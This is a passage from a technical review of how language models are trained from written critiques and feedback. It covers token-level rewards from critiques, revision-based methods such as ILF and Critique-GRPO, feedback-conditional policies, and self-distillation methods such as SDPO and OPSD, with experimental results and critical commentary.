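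The method depends on the quality of its debugger. With a 1.5-billion-parameter debugger, it scored 78.9% and 66.1%, slightly below plain GRPO, although Kumar and colleagues describe the gains from this debugger as meaningful. The method also needs a correct solution to every training problem, which is realistic for programming exercises but not for most other work.

Local rewards can also come from a judge that writes no critique. *Grad2Reward* (2026) measures how strongly each token influenced a judge model's verdict and divides the answer's reward among the tokens accordingly. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) does something similar with existing reward models, and argues that human annotation is too expensive for training a reward model that scores tokens. Text2Grad's annotation cost of $73 suggests that annotation by a model is affordable. *Grad2Reward*'s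 shares are all positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the answer's, whereas a critique can lead to positive rewards for some sentences and negative rewards for others in the same answer.

### From people's comments to labels

The idea of turning remarks into rewards predates today's language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested translating what people say into training data for a reward model. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, inferred rewards from how positively or negatively people commented on particular features of a task.

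A language model can also work out which situations a comment refers to. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, tested this with 26 participants, mostly university students. An agent crossed a grid of 5 by 10 squares in ten steps, each up or to the right. The participants could see the correct path but the agent couldn't. After each attempt, a participant wrote a comment, such as "Go above the clock", which referred to one of several household objects on the grid. GPT-4o then listed the squares the comment was about and labelled each one 1 (on the path) or 0 (off it). The agent estimated the probability that a square was on the path as

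(0.5 + number of 1s) / (1 + number of labels)

which is 50% for a square without labels and 75% after a single 1. It then took the path with the highest total, and the participant commented again, four times in all.

After four comments, the agent followed the correct path exactly in 25.5% of 51 trials, compared with 25.0% when it received true labels for every visited square. It never did so when participants picked the better of two paths or gave only an overall verdict, or even when it received the true score for each whole path. After one comment, the agent did better than after one round of true labels, because a comment can refer to a square that the agent hasn't visited yet, which ordinary rewards can't do, however detailed they are.

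These results come from participants who had instructions on how to write comments. Without instructions, the success rate was 0% in 45 trials, and the agent's average error was about the same as when participants picked between two paths. For example, people wrote that the agent should follow the gray path to the star, but the agent had to find out where both were. The instructions were to name good and bad steps or squares, without mentioning the path or the star, comparing attempts or giving directions such as "turn right". With these instructions, about 71% of the labels were correct. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also gave the same comments to five language models. Labels that all five produced were correct 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one produced, so a majority vote would remove many misreadings.

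In a smaller test, an agent learned to make an orange X on one face of a Rubik's cube from ten comments. Another agent, trained on a hand-written reward for each correct square, got stuck with three of the five squares right. Unlike a fixed reward, a person can see that an agent is stuck and write about the missing corner.

### A critic trained on agents' logs

Coding agents leave much longer records, and often nobody comments on them. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 151,837 segments of work by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each segment runs from a user's request until the agent marks the work as finished, and the average length is 38,000 tokens. The best available measure of success was *code survival*, the share of a segment's lines that remained in the final version the project accepted. The researchers could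 compute it for only 4% of segments.

To learn from the other 96%, they defined 24 features of a segment. Thirteen are faults of the agent, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action three times. Nine describe the user's reply, such as a correction, a complaint or a request to undo the work, and two describe infrastructure failures. OpenAI's o3 model read each segment and filled in the features without seeing what happened to the code. A critic with 4 billion parameters then learned to predict the features and, where known, the code's survival. The features identify the kind of fault but not where in the segment it occurred, so this feedback is less local than Text2Grad's.

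Wang and colleagues tested the critic on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every issue four times, and on 148 issues some attempts succeeded and others failed. On these 148, random choice picked a successful attempt 57.9% of the time. A critic trained only on code survival did so 63.6% of the time, and the critic that also learned the features did so 73.8% of the time, 15.9 points better than random choice. Over all 500 issues the gain is less than 5 points, because the choice makes no difference on the others.

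Much of the gain also seems to come from choosing between the two models. The critic beat chance by 14.8 points with four attempts from the mixed pool, but by only 3.9 points when all four came from Sonnet and 2.6 when all four came from Opus. The critic trained without the features did better on Sonnet, beating chance by 7.0 points, but fell 8.1 points below chance on Opus.

The critic can also save computation by accepting the first attempt that scores above 0.5. This *early stopping* beat a random choice by 17.7 points and needed an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight. The 17.7-point gain is hard to interpret because another critic, trained only on benchmark runs, gained 12.9 points from early stopping even though it chose worse than chance among the eight attempts.

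The critic has helped little so far as a source of training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on the segments with the highest scores, and it solved 239 of the 500 issues, up from 233. Training on segments whose code had fully survived raised this to 252. They also propose using the critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but didn't test this. One difficulty is that success on tests differs from success with users. On SWE-bench, attempts with too little testing succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others, but in real use the difference was about one point. Attempts with a request to undo the work succeeded 13 points less often in real use.

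### What the numbers leave out

All these methods convert text to numbers before the policy learns from it. A penalty on line 73 makes that line less likely, but the policy has to find the fix by sampling, even if the critique stated it. These methods therefore lose the extra saving that Xu and colleagues derived for feedback that includes a correction. They also produce the same update whether a critique marks a phrase as too formal or too casual.

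The labels can also mark the wrong parts of an answer. On open questions, GPT-4o agreed with only 46% of the tokens that Text2Grad's reward model marked as poor, and the reward model marked only 22% of the tokens GPT-4o had marked. On code, these figures were 84% and 71%. Human raters accepted 82% of the reward model's markings on open questions, perhaps because several ways of marking an answer can look reasonable. Text2Grad reports that fewer than 2.5% of quoted phrases were missing from the answer, but a phrase that appears in the answer can still be the wrong one to penalise.

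When a critique says that something is missing, the answer contains no phrase to match it. In an example from the Text2Grad paper, the critique objects that a summary leaves out a writer's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. GPT-4o marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor, although neither phrase is the fault the critique describes. Its instructions allow it to mark phrases that should make way for more important content. The policy therefore learns to write these phrases less often, but it has to produce the missing point by chance. Omissions in code are easier to handle because they often have an obvious location. In another example, a function failed to check two ways of joining a pair of strings, and the penalty fell on the loop where the checks belonged.

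Criticism of the whole answer is just as hard to assign to particular parts. If an argument presents its points in the wrong order, every sentence may be fine on its own, and Text2Grad can only penalise some of them. The instructions in the grid experiment ruled out remarks comparing one attempt with another. The OpenHands features apply to a whole segment, so they can record that work is incomplete or goes beyond the request, but they don't show the agent which of the 38,000 tokens to change.

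## Training on revised answers, or on answers labelled with their feedback

Developers can use critiques in training without turning their words into a reward. One method is to have a language model revise the answer. If a critic objects that a summary leaves out the writer's worry about rejection, the model can often add the missing point, which a span-level penalty can't do, and developers can then train on the improved summary. Another method is to keep the original answer and train the model to write it when shown the critique it received. Once the model has learned which answers go with which critiques, developers ask it for an answer that would earn praise.

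### Revise, select, fine-tune

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) introduced the revision method with only 100 human critiques. The same group later enlarged it and named it *Imitation learning from Language Feedback* (ILF). One round has five steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer.
3. A refinement model, which sees the question, the answer and the critique, writes several revisions.
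4. A selector picks the best revision.
5. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the original model writes this revision when it sees only the question.

The input in step 5 doesn't include the critique, so the model doesn't need one at inference time. The next round starts from the new model's answers.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) derives the loop from an ideal target, in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to exp(b · R(y)), where R is the answer's quality and b is a constant. Unlike the optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, this target doesn't include the reference model. Nobody can sample from it directly, so the loop samples revisions, which are probably good, and weights them by quality. As b grows, all the weight goes to the best revision, as in step 4. The derivation assumes that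 the sampling process is equally likely to produce each revision. This is rarely true, so the derivation motivates the method but guarantees little about its results.

Scheurer and colleagues set R to the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether the revision incorporated the critique. The method therefore does use a number, but only to choose among revisions.

The refinement model must be able to follow a critique. In a simple test, GPT-3 models had to delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence that contained up to ten. The 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Scheurer and colleagues therefore used only the largest models.

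For their main experiment, the researchers paid annotators to describe the most important flaw in each of 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. An instruction-tuned GPT-3 wrote the summaries and five revisions of each. The researchers fine-tuned plain GPT-3 on the selected revisions, and human judges compared its summaries with ones written by people.

| Model | Preferred to a human-written summary |
|---|---|
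| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

ILF's lead of 2.4 points over training on human-written summaries is about as large as its standard error. Using a reward model trained on simple comparisons to choose the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned model beat ILF, but took much more computation per summary. The combination in the last row did best, though its result comes from a separate round of judging. Its lead suggests that critiques and comparisons contain partly different information about what people want.

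The critiques explain only part of the improvement. Judges preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the refinement model had seen no critique, 63.9% when it had seen one, and 69.1% when the selector also chose among five revisions. Critiques had a clearer effect on content. Revisions fixed the main problem the critic raised 30.8% of the time without the critique, 49.6% with it, and 57.4% with both the critique and selection.

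Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to short Python exercises from MBPP, using unit tests to select revisions. They kept only exercises on which a 6.1-billion-parameter model had failed all 30 attempts. For each exercise, annotators explained what was wrong with one failed program and repaired it, which took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average. When the model used these critiques to revise the programs itself, only 2.0% of its revisions passed the tests, compared with 0.4% when it received critiques of other programs. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a copy of the model on 44 of the human repairs, which raised the pass rate to 19%. This copy repaired 78 more programs, and the researchers trained the original model on those repairs.

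The original model then solved 36% of the test exercises at the first attempt, up from 26%. Training on human repairs gave 33%, while training on the benchmark's reference solutions gave 22%, worse than no training. Chen and colleagues found that the reference solutions contain more code to which the model assigns very low probability, whereas the revisions are closer to the model's own style. When InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote both the critiques and the revisions, the trained model solved at most 25%. In a sample of its critiques, InstructGPT identified no faults in 14% of cases, although every program was faulty.

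In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, the journal version of this work, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) conclude that learning from human critiques is more efficient than learning from demonstrations alone. The code experiment only partly supports this, because ILF itself needed 44 human repairs and training directly on human repairs worked almost as well.

### Revisions inside reinforcement learning

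ILF trains only on successful revisions and needs new human critiques for every round. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) introduces *Critique-GRPO*, in which a model or a simple rule writes the critiques. The method adds the revisions to GRPO, which also learns from failures.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with ordinary GRPO on 4,000 mathematics questions. The model stopped improving after about 120 steps, and training on eight times as many questions made almost no difference. On 29% of the training questions, the trained model failed all four of its attempts, so it could learn nothing from the rewards on those questions. They then showed the model its failed solutions with one of three kinds of critique and asked it to revise the solutions.

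| Critique | Failed questions with at least one correct revision |
|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right final answer | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique by GPT-4o | 55.4% |

The first row shows roughly what a second attempt achieves by itself, so most of the repairs in the last row depend on the explanation. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) ran a more direct control with agents and also found that second attempts guided by a critic improved more than new attempts without one, given the same budget.

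But a step-by-step critique can contain the solution. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a problem about a sphere inside a cone, GPT-4o's critique lists the correct steps and ends with the correct answer, 7/25. The 55.4% therefore partly measures how well a small model can carry out a larger model's plan. Qwen3-8B, a stronger reasoning model, failed on only 3.75% of the questions after GRPO and corrected its answers to 20% of those with GPT-4o's critiques.

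Critique-GRPO turns such repairs into training data as follows:

1. The model makes n attempts at a question, and each gets a reward of 1 or 0 and a critique.
2. If all n attempts fail, the model revises each one with its critique in view. The method scores the revisions and keeps k of them, taking correct ones first.
3. The method computes advantages over the combined group and updates the model on all n + k answers, treating each as a response to the question alone.

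The advantage is calculated over the larger group, in the simpler form that leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_(n+k))

Suppose seven attempts fail and one revision is correct. The average reward is 1/8, so the revision has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.125. Without the revision, every advantage would be zero.

The model wrote the revision with the critique in view, and without the critique it may find some of the revision's tokens very unlikely. GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. For revisions, Critique-GRPO replaces this ratio with

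ρ = p / (p + γ)

where p is the token's current probability given only the question and the text so far, and γ is 0.1. Differentiating A · ρ shows that the update raises the token's log-probability with weight

A · γp / (p + γ)²

if we ignore GRPO's limit on large updates. The weight is greatest at p = 0.1, where it is 0.25A. It is about 0.09A for a token the model already gives a probability of 0.9, and 0.01A for one at 0.001. Training thus concentrates on tokens that the model finds unusual but not absurd. Zhang and colleagues also drop the KL penalty, so that the model can move further towards the revisions.

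The next table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct revisions only | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr.GRPO, a variant without the KL penalty | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6% | 66.0% |
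| Critique-GRPO, with the right final answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

More informative critiques gave better results on both models, and training took only 2% to 6% longer than with GRPO. The averages overstate the method's benefit, though, because they give two very small tests the same weight as the others. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Critique-GRPO beat Dr.GRPO by 22.5 points on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, and by 6.7 points on AIME 2024, which has 30. On the other six benchmarks, the average gain was one point for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B.

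Adding a random revision to each group improved the average for Qwen2.5-7B-Base by 0.6 points, and preferring correct revisions added 0.7. The new token weights added another 3.1, so a large part of the benefit depends on how strongly the model learns from unfamiliar text. A stronger critic doesn't seem essential, since Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% with its own critiques, almost the same as with GPT-4o's. But the critiques have to be right. Training became unstable when Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in them.

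Several other methods from 2026 use the same idea. *MulFeRL* also brings in critiques when every attempt in a group fails. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* trains the model on revisions both as answers to the question alone and as responses to the critique, so that it also gets better at using feedback. The two-turn method in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* is also related.

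### Keeping the feedback as a label

ILF and Critique-GRPO remove the critique from the input before training on the revision. Tayal and colleagues treat this as a central choice, and describe later work that keeps the critique in the input so the model can learn how answers and critiques correspond.

*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) uses simple labels. A training text might contain a question, the word "Bad" with a poor answer, and then the word "Good" with a better one. The model learns to predict the answers but not the labels. After training, the developer adds "Good" after a question and the model writes an answer. The two answers in a training text are often similar, so the model could do well in training by copying the first. To discourage this, the method randomly hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens.

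Human judges preferred summaries from the model trained with Chain of Hindsight 45.3% of the time and those from a model trained with RLHF 30.8% of the time, with the rest tied. But the labels came from ratings and fixed templates, and none explained what was wrong with a particular answer. More descriptive templates were hardly better than just "Good" and "Bad". Judges saw no difference in 74% of comparisons, preferred the descriptive version in 15% and preferred the simpler one in 11%. Chain of Hindsight is therefore evidence that a model can learn well from labelled answers, but not that it can learn well from detailed critiques.

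*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) followed with a method that beat PPO at making text less toxic and matched PPO at summarization with 20% of the training samples.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* extends the idea to free-form critiques. If one critic calls an answer redundant but correct, and another calls an answer compact but full of typos, both critiques may become a score of 0.8, although they are nearly opposite. The paper instead trains a *feedback-conditional policy* on triples of question, feedback and answer. The critique comes before the question, and the model learns to write the answer that received it. Poor answers are as usable as good ones, because the model learns each answer together with the criticism it received. When using the trained model, the developer replaces the critique with praise, such as a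 statement that the answer is correct, clear and compact.

### What a request for praise means mathematically

Let p(c | x, y) be the probability that the critic writes critique c about answer y to question x. If the reference model writes the answers, it produces y and receives c with probability π_ref(y | x) · p(c | x, y). Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of answers among those that received c:

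P(y | x, c) = π_ref(y | x) · p(c | x, y) / P(c | x)

The denominator P(c | x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers. The resulting distribution is the training target. When c is a particular piece of praise, c⁺, the target multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the probability that the answer would earn that praise.

The same distribution solves the KL-regularised objective of reinforcement learning if the reward is the log-probability of praise, r(x, y) = log p(c⁺ | x, y), and β is 1. The general solution multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Here exp(log p) is simply p, so

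π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · p(c⁺ | x, y) / Z(x) = P(y | x, c⁺)

because Z(x), the sum over all answers, is now P(c⁺ | x).

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the critic praises 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then 67% of the praised answers are correct, since 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 0.67. If the critic never made a mistake, all of them would be correct.

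A reinforcement learning algorithm can't easily maximise this reward directly. Developers can read the critique a user wrote, but they can't compute the probability that the user would have written some particular praise. The feedback-conditional policy π_θ therefore learns the target for all critiques together, by minimising the average of

KL( P(· | x, c) ‖ π_θ(· | x, c) )

over the critiques that occur. Only one part of this divergence depends on π_θ, and minimising it means maximising

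E[ log π_θ(y | x, c) ]

where the reference model writes y and the critic then writes c. This is ordinary supervised training, and it needs only samples of answers and their critiques.

A second, online stage improves the policy further. The model answers questions with praise in its input, the critic writes a new critique of each answer, and the model trains on the answer with the new critique in place of the praise. If it wrote a wrong answer when asked for a correct one, it learns that answer as an example of a wrong one. In the ideal case where every request uses the same praise, the formula gives answers distributed as π_ref · p², rescaled, after the first online round and π_ref · p³ after the second. This is equivalent to lowering β from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/3. In the example, one round raises the share of correct answers from 67% to 97%.

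### Results against reward-based training

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Base, with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the critic. The critic wrote a critique and gave a score from 0 to 10, and the GRPO baseline used these scores as rewards. Another baseline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trains only on correct answers.

| Training | Five mathematics benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
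| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The complete method matches the best reward-based result on each set, but leads by only 0.3 points. Matching GRPO without a reward in the update is notable, but the results don't show that models learn more from words than from scores. The experiment was unlikely to show this, because the critic's instructions for the summary judgement allowed general descriptions, such as "too long and complicated", and forbade any mention of where the answer went wrong or how to improve it.

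The paper's claim that the method works without verifiers or data filtering is also too strong. GPT-5-nano had access to the correct final answer when it judged correctness. For the first stage, the researchers discarded questions on which all eight attempts were right or all were wrong, then chose one right and one wrong answer to each remaining question. They also used the scores to collect the praise for later requests.

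The quality of the critiques had a fairly small effect. The method reached 32.8% on mathematics with comments in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I am confused", and 35.3% under the same settings with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. GPT-5-nano was given the correct answer when writing both kinds, so real users' comments would probably be less reliable.

### Unfamiliar revisions and undeserved praise

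Training on revisions asks the model to imitate text it might not have written by itself. Zhang and colleagues tried between one and seven first attempts for every revision, and seven worked best. With fewer first attempts, the model's choice of tokens suddenly became much more random late in training, and its accuracy fell. Scheurer and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on revisions moved GPT-3 further from its original distribution than fine-tuning on human-written summaries did. They had expected a model's revisions to be closer to GPT-3's own writing, as Chen and colleagues found for code.

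A revision can also depend on information that appears only in the critique. If a user asks for an email, then complains that it is too casual, the revision will be formal. Training on the revision without the complaint teaches the model to write formal emails to everyone who makes the same request.

The feedback-conditional policy avoids unfamiliar text because it trains only on the model's own answers, but it also never trains on a corrected one. If the critique is "division by zero, line 73", a revision method trains on the repaired program, whereas the feedback-conditional policy learns to write programs that crash on line 73 when given that critique. Hübotter and colleagues describe this difference by saying that such policies use feedback as a goal, while their own method uses it as information about how an attempt went.

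This limits what the policy can learn about problems it can't yet solve. If no answer from the reference model ever receives praise, P(c⁺ | x) is zero and the formula has no solution. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* suggests that a model can recombine what it has learned, as an image generator can draw a banana surfing after seeing bananas and surfers separately. A model that has seen some answers called correct but wordy, and others called concise but wrong, could write one that is correct and concise. That is plausible for style, but the experiments give little evidence that it works for questions the model always gets wrong, since the first stage discarded them.

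Asking for praise also helps only as far as the critic's praise is accurate. If the critic in the earlier example praised 30% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the share of correct answers among those it praised would be 25% instead of 67%, and one online round would raise that share only to 50%. Even accurate praise can cause problems when it is about something other than correctness. In the mathematics experiments, requests for concise answers produced shorter answers, which the critic praised for their brevity. The answers kept shrinking with each round and training became unstable until the researchers removed praise about length from the requests.

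Putting praise in the input can't give the model an ability it lacks. After the first stage, the policy solved 68.5% of problems on a 500-problem version of MATH when its input contained praise, compared with 63.8% for the untrained model. When the input instead described an incoherent and incomplete answer, it solved 17.1%. The model had evidently learned what the critiques meant, but it could lower its accuracy on request far more than it could raise it.

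## Using the model that has read the feedback as its own teacher

A language model can often write a better program once its prompt includes an error message such as "division by zero, line 73". Revision methods have the model write that better program and then train on it. *Self-distillation* keeps the failed program and, at each token, trains the model to match, without seeing the feedback, the prediction it makes when the feedback is in its prompt. The model trains on its own text, as a feedback-conditional policy does, but can still learn a correction, as it does from revisions.

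Distillation normally trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of a stronger one, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are the same model with different prompts, and the teacher is better only because its prompt contains more information. Hübotter and colleagues call this teacher the *self-teacher*. They released their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in January 2026.

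### How SDPO works

One round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes several answers to a question x (eight in the main experiments).
2. The environment checks each answer y and returns feedback f.
3. The self-teacher, with f in its prompt, re-scores the same answer. It writes nothing, but at every position it gives a probability for each possible next token.
4. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

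The loss for one answer is

L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) )

where θ stands for the model's parameters, y_<t for the answer before token t, and the dot for all possible next tokens. The stopgrad operator makes the update treat the teacher's probabilities as constants. Without it, the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

The gradient has the same form as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that every possible next token v has its own advantage at every position:

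A_t(v) = log( π_θ(v | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(v | x, y_<t) )

The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. The gradient also weights each token by the student's current probability for it, so a token to which the student gives almost no probability gets only a small update, even if the teacher gives it a high probability.

In an example from the paper, a user asks Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes "return list(range(1, n + 1))". Python's range stops just before its end value, so this list includes n. The user replies, "Don't include n." When the self-teacher re-scores the answer, its probabilities are close to the student's for most tokens but differ where the code sets the end of the range.

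Suppose that after "n" the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the closing bracket 0.1, and that these probabilities are reversed once the model has read the feedback. The plus sign then has an advantage of log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, and the bracket has +2.2. GRPO would give every token in the failed answer the same negative advantage. SDPO leaves the good tokens almost unchanged and raises the probability of the bracket, which is the correct token, even though the student didn't write it at that point. A span-level penalty would only discourage the plus sign.

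SDPO takes only slightly longer per step than GRPO because its extra work is scoring existing answers. A model can score all the tokens of an answer in parallel but has to write them one at a time. To save memory, SDPO computes separate advantages only for the student's most likely tokens at each position (20 in the coding experiments and 100 in the others) and groups the rest together.

### Results on contest problems

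Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems from early 2025. The model solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

The models were scored on the same problems they trained on, with a random half of the tests used for training and the full set for scoring. The comparison between the two methods is fair, but it measures how well each one masters a fixed set of problems rather than how well it handles new ones. For the same reason, SDPO's lead over Claude Sonnet 4, which scores 40.5% on the public leaderboard, means little.

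The error messages also account for less of the gain than one might expect. If any of the eight attempts passes, the teacher's prompt includes that program as a correct solution. It includes the error output only if none passes. The next table shows the student's scores from the first 60 training steps with different versions of the prompt.

| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
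|---|---|---|
| Error output only | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt only | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both kinds and the student's original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With error output alone, SDPO did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% after 80 steps. The large gain appeared only when the teacher could also use the student's own successes. The two sources complement each other because error output is available even on problems the student has never solved.

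Adding the original attempt to the prompt made the results worse. The teacher's new program then produced the same output as the failed one 30% of the time, up from 10%. Small models similarly copied their faulty tool calls when a transcript contained them.

SDPO gives the model more information than GRPO does and spreads it over individual tokens. To separate these effects, the researchers tested a version that averages the advantages in an answer and applies that average to every token. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback helps even when it is reduced to a single number. One likely reason is that the average can differ between eight failed attempts whose rewards are all 0. A version that adjusted only the most likely token at each position did better, and the full method did best.

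Fine-tuning on successful programs written by the self-teacher, which resembles the revision methods, reached only 42.7% and needed twice as many generations per step. It also weakened the model's other abilities the most. The average score on four tests of those abilities was 43.5 before training, 42.4 after SDPO, 41.8 after GRPO and 41.4 after this fine-tuning.

SDPO can also run without text feedback, using only successful attempts as the extra information. On science questions and tool use, with two models, it averaged 70.2% compared with GRPO's 66.6%, although GRPO scored higher on biology with both models. SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's.

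### Which models can teach themselves

Self-distillation works only if the model can make sense of the feedback. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO barely beat GRPO on the smallest models, and its lead grew with size up to 8 billion parameters. In the older Qwen2.5 family, it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Hübotter and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's. This helped the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) but did slightly worse than SDPO alone at 8 billion. They didn't test larger models, so we don't know whether the lead keeps growing.

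The teacher also has to stay stable. It shares the student's parameters, so each update changes the target of the next one. When the researchers used the student's latest parameters for the teacher, training eventually broke down and accuracy never rose above 36.1%. With a teacher frozen at the start of training, the best accuracy was 48.8%. Two compromises did slightly better. One gives the teacher a slow-moving average of the student's parameters:

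θ_teacher ← (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · θ_student

With α = 0.01, the moving average reached 49.3%. The other compromise, which keeps the teacher's predictions close to those of the initial teacher, reached 50.6%. The moving average's lead of 0.5 points over the frozen teacher is within the margin of error, but accuracy averaged over training was about a point higher with either compromise than with the frozen teacher. The student can also outperform its initial teacher. In the experiment with both kinds of information, the student ended at 48.3%, while the initial teacher solved 42.5% even with extra information in its prompt.

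Later work found problems with both frozen and moving teachers. *DualOPSD* (2026) reports that the mismatch between the student and a frozen teacher grows during training, which makes it harder for the student to learn. Moving the teacher towards the student reduces the mismatch, but may also make the teacher less sensitive to the extra information, which is its only advantage over the student.

### Learning during the search for one solution

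Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from a problem before the model has solved it, so Hübotter and colleagues also used it to search for a solution to a single problem. Qwen3-8B made 16 attempts, received feedback, updated its parameters and tried again. They compared this with sampling independent attempts from the unchanged model, and with a long conversation that kept the feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt.

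The experiment used 19 problems on which a set of 64 independent attempts produces a solution less than half the time, and allowed 2,750 attempts per run. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, independent sampling in 41.5% and the conversation in 35.6%. SDPO also solved one problem that neither other method solved.

The threefold speed-up that the paper reports is the reduction in attempts needed for a 22% chance of success on the nine hardest problems. The average number of attempts on those problems fell by only a fifth, from 2,180 to 1,739, counting each failed run as 2,750 attempts. On 8 of the 19 problems, SDPO needed more attempts on average than independent sampling. The set includes only problems that at least one of the methods solved.

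Surprisingly, the self-teacher usually couldn't solve these problems either. Its initial accuracy was 0% on 15 of the 19, even with feedback in its prompt. Its token probabilities still helped the student towards a solution over many updates, because recognising that one line is wrong is easier than writing the whole program.

### Showing the teacher a worked solution

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a closely related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), within days of SDPO. In OPSD, the teacher's prompt contains a reference solution from the training data instead of feedback on the student's attempt. The teacher stays frozen, and the loss is usually the *forward KL* divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), whereas SDPO uses *reverse KL*, KL(student ‖ teacher). Forward KL penalises the student most for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under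 the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it most for favouring tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

OPSD matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics using one answer per problem, cut off at 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Generating less text doesn't reduce training time proportionally. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the field, cites a measurement with equal token budgets in which one OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and one GRPO step took 11.2. The review also points out that OPSD's 43.9% on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, comes from the best checkpoint, and the score at the end of training was 41.1%.

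A reference solution gives the teacher more information than an error message, but it also changes predictions that didn't need to change. Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher and student often differed most on stylistic words rather than mathematical ones, so they capped how much any one token could add to the loss. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the teacher's signal comes partly from the change of context, not only from the meaning of the extra information.

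A good critique can avoid much of this. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the correct steps of the student's reasoning word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones. Distilling from a teacher that had this critique scored 5.27 points higher than distilling from one that had the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. The critique changed the teacher's predictions only where the student's reasoning was wrong, whereas the reference solution changed them at every token, including correct ones.

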